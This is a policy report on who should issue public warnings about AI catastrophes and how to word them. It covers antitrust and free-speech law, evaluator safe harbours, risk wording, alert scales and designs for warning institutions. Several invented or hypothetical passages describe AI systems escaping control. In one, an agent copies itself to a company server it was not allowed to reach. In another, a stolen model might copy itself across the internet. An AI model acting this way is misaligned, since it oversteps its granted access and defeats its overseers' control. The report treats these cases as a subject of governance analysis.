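On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

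The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege more than that rivals behaved alike. Four companies endorsing a slowdown on the same Saturday looks coordinated, but the others could have been responding independently to an essay that one of them published. The Supreme Court recognised in 1961 that companies are free to ask the government for rules that would limit competition.

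A real pact to slow down would be much riskier, even if everyone who joined it sincerely feared a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing shows that it will admit embedded evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. A plaintiff could present that condition as an invitation to collude.

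Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work could proceed without one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with the fear of antitrust liability, because executives need to know when a warning could count as an agreement with competitors.

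### Could the United States ban unofficial AI warnings?

A warning monopoly like Taiwan's would almost certainly fail in an American court. Under the First Amendment, a law that singles out speech by its subject must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest (*Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, 2015). Courts are even more suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security.

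Preventing panic over a false warning might well count as a compelling interest, but a total ban would silence true warnings too. Even false statements have some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and four justices suggested that the government could expose liars by publishing a database of real recipients. A quick official assessment of an unofficial AI warning would serve the same purpose.

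The government would have a better case against a warning that included dangerous technical details. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Regulators can also punish radio and television stations that broadcast a report of a catastrophe they know is false, if the broadcast foreseeably causes substantial public harm. The rule does not apply to someone who is sincerely mistaken.

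Free-speech law gives much less protection to the people who hold the evidence. Under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the government may discipline its employees for what they say as part of their official duties, so a scientist at CAISI could lose her job over an unauthorised warning. The First Amendment does not restrict private companies, which can enforce many confidentiality agreements.

The government could also punish a company without censoring it. Nolan reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August 2026, a district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it. In September, a divided appeal panel in another court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear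 the case. The dispute is about military use, not a catastrophe warning, but it will affect how safe companies feel contradicting the government.

### Should evaluators have a safe harbour?

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to close their accounts. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which safety tests require. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue.

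Such a promise would protect only the testing, so evaluators would need separate protection for publishing their conclusions. The main objection to that protection is that people who can't be sued may become careless. An unfounded warning could ruin a small developer, and an unfounded reassurance could persuade people to use a dangerous model.

Credit rating agencies, like some AI evaluators, judge products for the companies that sell them. For years they faced little legal risk for bad ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top marks to mortgage investments that later collapsed. In 2010 Congress exposed them to the same liability as other experts whose opinions appear in a registration statement. The agencies then refused to let companies include their ratings in those statements. Within days, regulators let issuers of asset-backed securities leave the ratings out, because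 that market could not otherwise function.

This history favours limited protection over complete immunity. Legislators could give evaluators the defence that SB 53 already gives developers for honest and reasonable statements. They could also require evaluators to publish their methods and give the company a short time to reply. Judges would also need the power to dismiss weak claims early, because even an evaluator who wins may have paid lawyers for eight years. California gives state officials broader immunity for earthquake warnings, but those officials, unlike AI evaluators, have no clients and do not choose what to inspect.

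## How should a small and uncertain risk be worded and displayed?

Even an honest and lawful warning can mislead people, because they react differently to the same probability when its wording changes. Researchers have tested this mostly with medicines and diseases, so the results may not carry over exactly to AI.

### Percentages and "1 in 200"

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,500 people in Britain in mid-2020. In one experiment, participants imagined receiving an estimate of their own risk of dying if they caught the disease. They rated five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, on a 100-point sliding scale from "very low risk" to "very high risk". For risks of 1% or more, people who saw "1 in X" gave ratings about 30 points higher than people who saw percentages. Ratings for "X in 100" and "X in 1,000" fell in between. The format mattered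 less at 0.1%, the figure closest to the low-probability AI risks discussed here.

Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on health risks. They judged the evidence for this "1 in X" effect strong, although 6 of the 22 findings did not show it.

These experiments can't establish which format is right, because no slider position is correct for a 1% risk. Freeman and colleagues recommended giving mainly percentages, with the number of people out of 10,000 alongside for balance. A fixed denominator also makes risks easier to compare. The larger risk has the larger number when the choice is between 50 in 10,000 and 5 in 10,000, but 1 in 200 is a larger risk than 1 in 2,000 even though 200 is the smaller number.

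Experts often recommend natural frequencies. In the strict sense, these are counts from a single group that let a reader work out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability, so "1 in 200" by itself isn't one. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 weeks bring a swarm of small earthquakes, and a large earthquake follows in 1 of those 100 weeks and in 1 of the other 9,900. The reader can easily see that the chance of a large earthquake after a swarm is 1 in 100. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of such problems correctly with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies.

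Natural frequencies help less with very rare events. Demichelis and Ongaro (2024) explain in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* that the format works by making the base rate obvious, so even a large increase looks negligible when the base rate is tiny. If the chance of a disaster rises from 1 in a million to 100 in a million, the reader still sees 999,900 cases in which nothing happens. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight but ignore those below some personal cut-off. Pictures are little help, because a grid of a million icons is unreadable.

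A natural frequency requires a set of cases to count. "In 3 of 1,000 worlds like ours, AI causes a catastrophe" is misleading because it sounds like a record of observations, when we have observed only our own world.

### Words such as "rare" and "unlikely"

European drug regulators call a side effect "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies of how people interpret such words, reports that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, which is at least 100 times the risk that regulators mean by the word. Numbers reduce the error but don't eliminate it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, who estimated the chance of a "rare" side effect at 18% on average when they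 saw only the word and at 2.1% when they saw the figure.

But "unlikely" can also reassure people. In 1999 the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that readers were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of working than one whose success was "quite uncertain", although they thought the two phrases meant similar probabilities. The experts at L'Aquila chose wording like "a large earthquake is unlikely", which draws attention to the chance that nothing will happen, whereas "a large earthquake is possible" draws attention to the disaster.

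Official scales assign probability ranges to words such as "likely" and "unlikely", but the ranges differ between organizations. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" starts at 66% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and at 60% for NATO. American intelligence agencies call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while the IPCC calls it "unlikely".

Readers also ignore the scales unless the numbers appear in the sentence. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average when the sentence contained only words, and by 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. A pop-up or a link to the official table helped much less. In an earlier test with sentences from IPCC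 reports, people opened the table only one time in eight.

For rare disasters, a worse fault is that the scales have no terms to distinguish between very low probabilities. The lowest term on the American intelligence scale covers 1% to 5%, and the IPCC's covers everything below 1%. A risk that rose a hundredfold, from 0.005% to 0.5%, would remain "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale.

### Describing a change in the risk

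Over 100 studies of health information show that people respond more to relative differences, such as "cuts the risk in half", than to absolute ones, such as "reduces the risk by 2%" (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*). Demichelis and Ongaro suggest that the usual advice to prefer absolute figures might be reversed for rare disasters, because relative figures may prompt more people to act.

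Relative figures persuade partly by hiding how small the risk is. Someone who prepared because of a "hundredfold increase" and later learned that it was a rise from 0.01% to 1% might trust the next warning less. It is safer to give the old and new probabilities in the same sentence, though some people will still misunderstand them. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* told dentists that 4 in 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth and that a treatment cut this risk by a quarter. The treatment would therefore help 1 patient in 100, but many dentists thought it would help 25 in 100. Dentists who saw absolute numbers did only slightly better.

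A probability also means little without a period and a group. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises statements like "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" and prefers "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". The choice of period can affect how large a risk seems. Demichelis and Ongaro describe evidence that daily figures feel more immediate than yearly ones, but also that the larger counts over longer periods impress people more. The second effect seems stronger, except over periods longer than a lifetime.

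A speaker can make a risk look larger or smaller by choosing the period it covers. A constant risk of 0.1% a month is about 1.2% a year and 11% over ten years. The fairest choice is the period in which people would have to act, plus a longer one if the danger will persist.

The experiments are less clear on whether to print a range. Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons of a single figure with a range or a graph of the uncertainty. In five, showing the uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and in the other seven it made no difference. So there is no good reason to fear that ranges will make people dismiss a danger. But a test of earthquake maps showed that describing the uncertainty in words can have that effect.

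### What users made of aftershock forecasts

Schneider, McDowell and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* by interviewing five American emergency managers. The managers wanted to know where aftershocks were almost certain to occur or not occur, and where the forecast was low but uncertain enough that a bad surprise was possible.

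The researchers then divided 884 people from California, Oregon and Washington into four groups. One group saw only a map of the expected number of aftershocks. Another also saw a separate map of the uncertainty, a third saw a map with paler colours for uncertain areas, and the last saw two maps showing the lowest and highest numbers that were reasonably likely. Everyone had to say which of two places would have more aftershocks.

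In some pairs, both places had the same low forecast, but one forecast was much more uncertain. The place with the more uncertain forecast was the right answer, because the number of aftershocks can't fall far below a low forecast but can rise far above it. People with the lowest-and-highest maps chose it about 88% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a separate uncertainty map and 14% for those with the paler colours. The last two groups seem to have taken "uncertain" to mean "less likely", even though everyone had correctly answered a question beforehand about what high uncertainty meant.

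Schneider and colleagues concluded that the lowest-and-highest maps conveyed surprises best. But people who were shown nothing about uncertainty still chose the right place 86% of the time, perhaps because of where it was on the map. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the label "uncertain" can mislead people than that a pair of maps helps them understand surprises. This supports writing "between 0.1% and 2%" rather than "highly uncertain" in a warning.

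Different people want different things from a forecast. *Meet the people where they are* (Schneider, Wein and colleagues, 2025) found that needs in El Salvador, Mexico and the United States varied more by profession than by country. *Long-term Communication of Aftershock Forecasts* (Wein, McBride and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Canterbury earthquake sequence in New Zealand, suggested that aftershock scenarios could be more useful if they included likely damage and advice on preparing. The 20 forecasting experts consulted for a 2024 review by Leila Mizrahi, Irina Dallo and others agreed that forecasters should develop their messages with the people who will use them.

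The US Geological Survey's standard aftershock text follows much of this advice. It opens by advising people to be ready for more earthquakes, then gives the chance of a larger one within a stated period and the expected number of smaller ones.

### Alert levels, colours and a clock

Many warning systems give a level instead of a probability. These systems differ greatly in how much they help readers know what to do.

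| System | What determines the level | What a member of the public should do |
|---|---|---|
| US volcano alerts, from Normal to Warning | How restless the volcano is and how dangerous an eruption would be | Follow local officials, who decide on closures and evacuations |
| Japanese volcano alerts, 1 to 5 | How far the danger extends | Stay away from the crater at level 2, leave home at level 5 |
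| Torino asteroid scale, 0 to 10 | Chance of a collision and its energy | Usually nothing, while astronomers keep observing |
| US terror alert, five colours, 2002 to 2011 | Officials' judgement of the threat | Be vigilant |
| IPCC terms | Probability, with a separate rating of confidence | Nothing specific, since the panel does not prescribe policy |
| Doomsday Clock | A board's judgement of several global dangers | Nothing specific |

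Levels are quick to read, and some participants in the Covid-19 survey wanted a risk calculator to simply call their risk high or low, though others did not. Colours can also work well on maps. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to protect themselves from a tornado when the map showed its probability in shades of red than when it used a rainbow of colours or only an outline. In another, people made better decisions about evacuating when bushfire maps were shaded than when they showed only a boundary.

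Those maps showed people how the danger varied from place to place. A single colour for a whole country, such as the American terror alert used, gives much less information. The national alert never dropped below yellow, the middle of its five levels, and people could not tell what to do differently under orange. A government task force reported in 2009 that the public had little confidence in the system. Its replacement, introduced in 2011, issues alerts that describe the threat, recommend actions and expire on a set date.

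People can also take a low alert level as a sign that they are safe. When Japan's Mount Ontake erupted in September 2014 and killed 63 hikers, it was at level 1, which the Meteorological Agency then labelled "Normal". The agency changed the label the following year to a reminder that the volcano is active. In New Zealand, alert levels describe a volcano's present state, not the chance of an eruption. Scientists raised Whakaari from level 1 to level 2 three weeks before the fatal eruption of 2019, but tour companies kept taking visitors there.

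The Torino scale has clearer definitions, and astronomers rewrote them in 2005 so that the lower levels would cause less alarm. But the scale is still coarse, so the asteroid 2024 YR4 stayed at level 3 while its chance of hitting Earth rose from about 1% to 3.1%.

Specialists use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the background risk:

$$\text{score}=\log_{10}\frac{P}{fT}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of impact, $f$ is the yearly rate of impacts at least that powerful, and $T$ is the number of years until the possible collision. A score of 0 means the risk equals the background risk, and a score of 2 means it is a hundred times as high. Even at its peak, 2024 YR4 scored slightly below 0. This scale is the most informative about how unusual a danger is, but it requires a base rate, which AI catastrophes lack.

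The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947 and can set it without data of that kind. The artist who designed the clock first set it at seven minutes to midnight because she thought that looked good. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved it to 85 seconds to midnight. The clock attracts attention every year, but halving the time to midnight doesn't mean that the danger has doubled. Nobody could show that a setting was wrong, because the clock doesn't specify an event, period or probability.

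AI warning levels would be worth having only if each had a published trigger and a specific action, as Japan's volcano levels do. OpenAI defines its "Critical" rating, but a hospital manager who reads the definition still has to look elsewhere to find out what to do.

### What an AI warning should contain

These experiments and failures, together with the cases in earlier sections, suggest eight fields:

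- The event, with its size and place. California's 2016 notice gave the wrong size of earthquake.
- The period. Readers could easily mistake Amodei's "6 to 12 months" for the date of an AI takeover of the internet.
- The base rate and the change, as two absolute figures in the same format.
- The evidence, with real incidents kept apart from laboratory tests.
- Confidence and dissent, preferably as a range, with the reason why some experts disagree.
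- The issuer, and what it or its sources stand to gain.
- Recommended action for each audience. Demichelis and Ongaro note that people who understand a risk may still do nothing, because acting has its own dangers, because they expect the authorities to act, or because they don't know what to do.
- A review date and an expiry date, so that an old warning doesn't linger like the yellow terror alert.

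The issuer should also publish corrections in the same place as the warning. Deanna Sellnow and her colleagues recommend prompt corrections, according to *Better communication key to cutting earthquake death toll, experts say*. They studied how earthquake scientists changed their communication after L'Aquila.

The following specimen is invented, including the country, the organisations, the AI model and all the figures.

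| Field | Invented warning, 29 May 2031 |
|---|---|
| Summary | The chance that a cyberattack will cause a major power cut in Norland in June has risen from about 0.05% to about 0.5%. It will probably not happen, but we cannot rule it out, and some simple precautions are worth taking now. |
| Event | A cyberattack cuts off power to at least one million people in Norland for 24 hours or more. |
| Period | 1 to 30 June 2031. |
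| Usual chance | About 0.05% a month (5 in 10,000). Forty countries with similar power grids had four such attacks in 200 months. |
| Chance now | About 0.5% (50 in 10,000). Panel members' estimates range from 0.1% to 2%. |
| Evidence | On 27 May thieves released a copy of the AI model Kestrel without its safeguards. In tests, Kestrel took control of 9 of 12 simulated grid networks. We know of no attempt to use it against a real one. |
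| Confidence and dissent | Low confidence. Five of our seven members think the risk is at least ten times the usual level. Two put it at 0.1%, because attackers would still need equipment they cannot reach over the internet. |
| Issuer and interests | The Norland AI Hazards Panel, which the government funds. Kestrel's developer ran eight of the tests. It sells security software and could profit from this warning. A university ran the other four, and Kestrel succeeded in three. |
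| Action | Grid companies: switch off unnecessary remote access by 3 June and have staff ready to run equipment by hand. Hospitals: test backup generators this week. Households: check that you have a torch and a day's drinking water. You do not need to leave home or change your plans. |
| Review and expiry | We will review this warning on 8 June. It ends on 30 June unless we renew it. On 1 July we will publish whether the event happened. |

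The summary avoids a yes-or-no alarm by giving a probability and stating that the attack will probably not happen. It avoids an anti-alarm by adding, in the same sentence, that the panel can't rule the attack out, and by including precautions, which give people a reason not to relax completely. Both probabilities are in one sentence, so a journalist would have to cut part of it to report only a "tenfold increase". If June passes without an attack, nobody can fairly call the warning a false alarm, and the panel can add the result to its record.

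The text could still fail if a spokesperson told a television interviewer that there was nothing to worry about, so the panel should give its spokespeople the same summary to read out. It should also test the template on a few hundred people beforehand by asking them how likely they think the attack is, what they should do and whether the panel has promised that they are safe.

### When nobody can defend a number

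Nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance of most AI catastrophes, so the rows about probability would have to be different for them. Leaving those rows blank would be a mistake, because it could falsely reassure people. Demichelis and Ongaro point out that in L'Aquila, when experts said nobody could predict an earthquake, people took this to mean that none would come.

If the invented panel were worried instead that Kestrel might copy itself across the internet and escape human control, it could write: "We give no probability, because there are no comparable events to count and no tested way to estimate one. This does not mean the chance is negligible." The warning should then describe what would have to go wrong, which of those steps testers have already seen, and what findings would make the panel more or less worried. If members want to give personal estimates, the warning can report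 the full range and label the estimates as opinions.

The warning should then recommend actions that are worthwhile across most of that spread, such as keeping secure backups and limiting what AI agents can reach. It should not use words like "serious" or "low" in place of a numerical estimate, since readers will turn them into numbers of their own.

### When the details would help an attacker

In the specimen, the panel doesn't explain how Kestrel broke into the simulated networks. A grid company needs to know which connections to close, but publishing the method would help anyone who had downloaded the stolen model. The panel could send the technical details privately to the grid companies first, and publish only the event, the probability and the precautions. If the model's name would help criminals find it, the panel could leave that out of the public version too.

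If the panel withholds evidence from a warning, it should tell readers what kind of evidence is missing, why, how much the conclusion depends on it, and which independent experts have seen it. METR did much of this when Anthropic redacted its report. Readers can then give the warning less weight if they don't trust those experts.

Secrecy should also have an end date where possible. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. That works because a fix makes the details much less dangerous. Instructions for making a virus more contagious have no equivalent fix, so an evaluator may have to keep them secret indefinitely. It can still tell the public that the model produced them.

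## How could authority over AI warnings be divided?

A well-worded warning does little good if the people who hold the evidence cannot publish it. Since 2024, researchers and former officials have proposed several institutions for handling AI emergencies, though they have written more about informing officials than about informing the public. The options fall roughly into four designs, which divide the five powers differently.

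| | One government agency | Scientific council | Clearing house | Open publication beside an official voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agency demands it | The council asks for it | Developers and researchers send it to a coordinator | Companies, evaluators, employees and officials each hold some |
| Estimate | The agency | The council | The coordinator and expert groups | Anyone |
| Publication | The agency alone | The council | The coordinator, if anyone | Anyone, but only one body's warnings are official |
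| Advice | The agency | Officials | Expert groups, mostly in private | Anyone |
| Orders | The agency or ministers | Officials | Existing regulators | Existing regulators |
| Main failure | Capture | Delay | Secrecy | Conflicting messages |

### One agency that speaks for the government

Some countries allow only one official body to issue earthquake or storm warnings. Nobody seems to have proposed this rule for AI, but two proposals would create the kind of agency it would require.

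In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues recommended a US government office to forecast dangerous AI abilities, write response plans and alert the president in an emergency. They looked for gaps in how officials would detect a threat, report it to their superiors and respond in three imagined crises: an AI system that speeds up AI research until it escapes control, a foreign state that steals a powerful model, and a freely downloadable model that helps people make biological weapons.

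A junior official might not know whom to tell about an alarming report, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with company researchers, and auditors stationed inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. They would have the government halt development, secure the model and gather experts in the first 48 hours after it detects a runaway acceleration, but they did not include telling the public among these steps.

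In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a White House AI risks council. Company technical leaders would meet intelligence and security officials every week and produce a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible scenarios. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new law or agency. With weekly meetings, a report arriving at a random time would wait an average of three and a half days for the next one.

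The best argument for a single agency is that everyone knows who is responsible. The agency can also combine evidence from rival companies with secret intelligence, which no outsider can do. It need not be slow, either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. As of 1979, any official could write an alert, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. According to a declassified CIA report, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one in CRITIC's first year. This is good evidence that a single agency can alert a few officials quickly, but weaker evidence that it would warn the public quickly, because a president can receive an alarming message without anyone worrying about panic.

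Critics fear that politicians or companies will capture the agency, and CAISI's recent history gives them reason to. The centre, now renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the White House could mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more prominence and money to the centre, whose $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. But if only CAISI had been authorized to issue warnings, nobody else in the United States could have issued them when it stopped publishing.

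Companies could gain influence more directly by regulating themselves. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Companies understand their models better than officials do, which is the usual argument for self-regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups instead asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and compulsory audits by independent evaluators.

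Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers take reasonable care. The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published separate principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Powers to test and block models would not by themselves require officials to inform the public.

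### A council that publishes while officials decide

Jordan's earthquake commission wanted independent experts to interpret the forecasts and officials to decide what to do. An AI council set up this way would publish its assessments without asking permission but could not order anyone to act.

Washington has a body that looks similar, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2026 the White House task force agreed to commission a report from it on three kinds of AI risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. The task force has 120 days to finish its own work, which would take it to around 12 February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). But the advisers serve the president, and one of their co-chairs, David Sacks, has already dismissed public alarm about AI.

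A council separates the risk estimate from the consequences of acting on it, and it can publish minority views, which a government spokesperson rarely does. Hastings-Woodhouse would give experts more power. Under this proposal, if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI, Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Officials couldn't ignore the board, but its members would have to answer for the consequences of stopping, the pressure that the earthquake scientists wanted to spare their experts.

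A council's main weakness is delay. If it reports once a year, it will be six months late on average with each development, and an emergency meeting helps only if someone has told the members about the emergency. Members also depend on others for evidence. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would address this by giving independent experts much the same safety information that developers share with each other.

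Governments can also remove advisers they dislike. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the federal government has dismissed hundreds of its scientific advisers since President Trump took office. Fixed terms and appointments by several bodies would make a council harder to purge, though a legislature could still abolish it.

### A clearing house for reports

A clearing house collects reports of danger and passes them to people who can do something about them. Kolt and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google DeepMind, set out who should receive what:

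- Government alone would see how a company trains and plans to use its models.
- Government, other participating developers and independent experts would see test results, incidents, near misses and safety measures.

A developer would receive reports only if it also contributed them. Competitors and experts could get versions without the reporting company's name, while trusted government bodies would know who had sent them. These rules address the risk that a company that reports a failure will lose customers, be sued or help a rival. Kolt and colleagues note that compulsory disclosure could also discourage rigorous testing. They suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith and penalties for those that misreport.

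Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, turned this idea into a two-layer early warning system for models that companies use internally, where regulation is weakest. The first layer builds on a 2024 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists and works as follows:

1. A company tester, outside researcher or government evaluator reports a dangerous ability, a loss-of-control sign, a security breach or a failure of the model's safety training.
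2. A government coordinator judges how serious it is and looks for similar reports from other companies.
3. The coordinator sends it to an expert group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage.
4. The group follows a plan written in advance, which may include cutting a model's network access, and takes the gravest cases to the National Security Council.

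The second layer ties each model's safeguards to measures of its risk. One of them, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

$$\text{ECAR}=C\times A\times R$$

$C$ is the effective computing power used in training. $A$ measures how independently the model can act, and $R$ measures how many systems and users it can affect. Both run from 0 to 1, relative to the most extreme systems in the industry. For example, a hypothetical model with $C=100$, $A=0.5$ and $R=0.1$ scores $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5$. If its developer connects it to many more systems and $R$ rises to 0.8, it scores 40, although the model hasn't changed. The score doesn't include a probability, so a coordinator could use it to decide which report to read first but not to publish a forecast.

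Mehta expects critics to object that such numbers may look rigorous and give false assurance, and proposes testing them in exercises. The coordinator's ability to see across companies seems more valuable than the formula. If one trick defeats the safeguards of two companies' models in the same month, each company may treat it as a fault in its own model, but a coordinator would see that the whole industry has a problem.

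Companies would also need to know what the others will do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of "if-then" plans. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A rotating independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond. Mengesha cites climate-game experiments in which players stopped cooperating when they did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate. The registry can't show companies where the threshold is, but it can reduce their uncertainty about each other. Companies may still resist the registry because a written trigger takes away their freedom to decide later.

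A clearing house may inform the public last, or not at all. Mengesha would allow wide access to the scenarios but restrict the plans. Defenders of a clearing house reply that people report more when they trust the recipient. American pilots have sent NASA confidential reports of near misses since 1976, partly because NASA cannot take away their licences. NASA publishes the reports without names. As an example, Mehta has the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive reports, but the bureau seems less likely to win that trust after the department's June order against Anthropic.

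### Many voices and one official one

Under the fourth design, companies, evaluators, universities and employees publish what they find, and the state names one body to issue its own warnings. American earthquake law and British practice on AI both work roughly this way.

The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, written by AI company employees, called for part of this design. According to the letter, as quoted by Wasil and colleagues, companies then had "only weak obligations" to share safety information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Newer laws have strengthened obligations to governments much more than obligations to civil society. ARI's letter also asked for evaluations to be transparent as well as independent, and for states to keep the power to go further than Congress.

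If many groups can issue warnings alongside an official body, no single minister, company or committee can silence them all. Critics worry about unfounded alarms. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of raising one in a given year, and they act independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. Each group may also have something to sell, such as shares or security software. The official body can't prevent this, but it can quickly say which claims it has checked. To do that, it would need staff and a duty to reply within days to any warning that meets a published standard of evidence.

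Outsiders also have little to publish about unreleased models, and confidentiality agreements usually bind the insiders who know more.

### Three cases

The following three cases are invented, and the timings are rough judgements based on how existing bodies have behaved. In the first, an AI agent copies itself to a company server it was not supposed to reach, and engineers shut it down two days later. Nobody outside the company is affected. In the second, a government evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, which the previous model could not do. In the third, the median expert estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 rises from 2% to 10% over three years, even though no incident has occurred.

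| | Incident inside a company | Sharp rise in a government test | Slow rise in expert concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Agency speaks in weeks, or never if the company need not report | Agency speaks in days or weeks, unless ministers object | Probably nobody speaks, because nothing triggers a warning |
| Scientific council | Council speaks in months, if anyone tells it | Council speaks in weeks, if testers share their data | Council speaks in its next report, unless members cannot agree on a text |
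| Clearing house | Coordinator tells other companies in days, but confidentiality may keep it from the public | Coordinator tells defenders in days and the public later, if at all | Probably nobody speaks, because there is no report to pass on |
| Open publication | Company or employee speaks at any time, or never if contracts deter them | Official body speaks in days or weeks, but outsiders cannot test the model | Many people speak at once and disagree |

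A clearing house handles the company incident best. California's law would not clearly require a report, since nobody was hurt, so an agency that relied on that law might never learn of the incident. Kolt and colleagues want companies to report near misses, and Mehta's categories include models that copy themselves. Another developer using similar software could then close the same gap within days. Removing the company's name might not keep it anonymous for long, since Kolt and colleagues concede that readers can sometimes guess the developer from the tests a report describes.

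The public has a weaker claim to immediate notice of this incident, because people could do nothing about it that week. But it has a claim to know how often such incidents happen. A coordinator could publish a monthly count by type, without names, and a council could say whether a rise reflected worse behaviour or better reporting.

For the virus test, the agency already has the evidence, so how quickly it issues a warning depends on politics. Britain took almost two weeks to confirm the danger rating that OpenAI had already announced for GPT-6.2 Astra. The clearing house would first alert companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can screen orders more strictly. This head start is useful because the public can do little to protect itself from a virus that does not yet exist. A council would check whether the test was sound. Open publication loses much of its advantage here because universities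 can't repeat a test on a model they don't have.

A system that waits for an event before issuing a warning would not respond to the slow rise in concern. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year. The two-year limit is the bigger obstacle, because most of the experts' concern is about later years. The probability cutoff matters less, because even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 averages about 1 in 65,000 a year, which is above the cutoff.

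Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index that would rise if models improved unusually fast, but it would not measure changes in expert opinion. A council could investigate why opinion had changed, for example whether experts had seen new evidence or the survey had reached different people. The council might reasonably conclude that no public warning was justified, since concern can spread among experts without any new facts.

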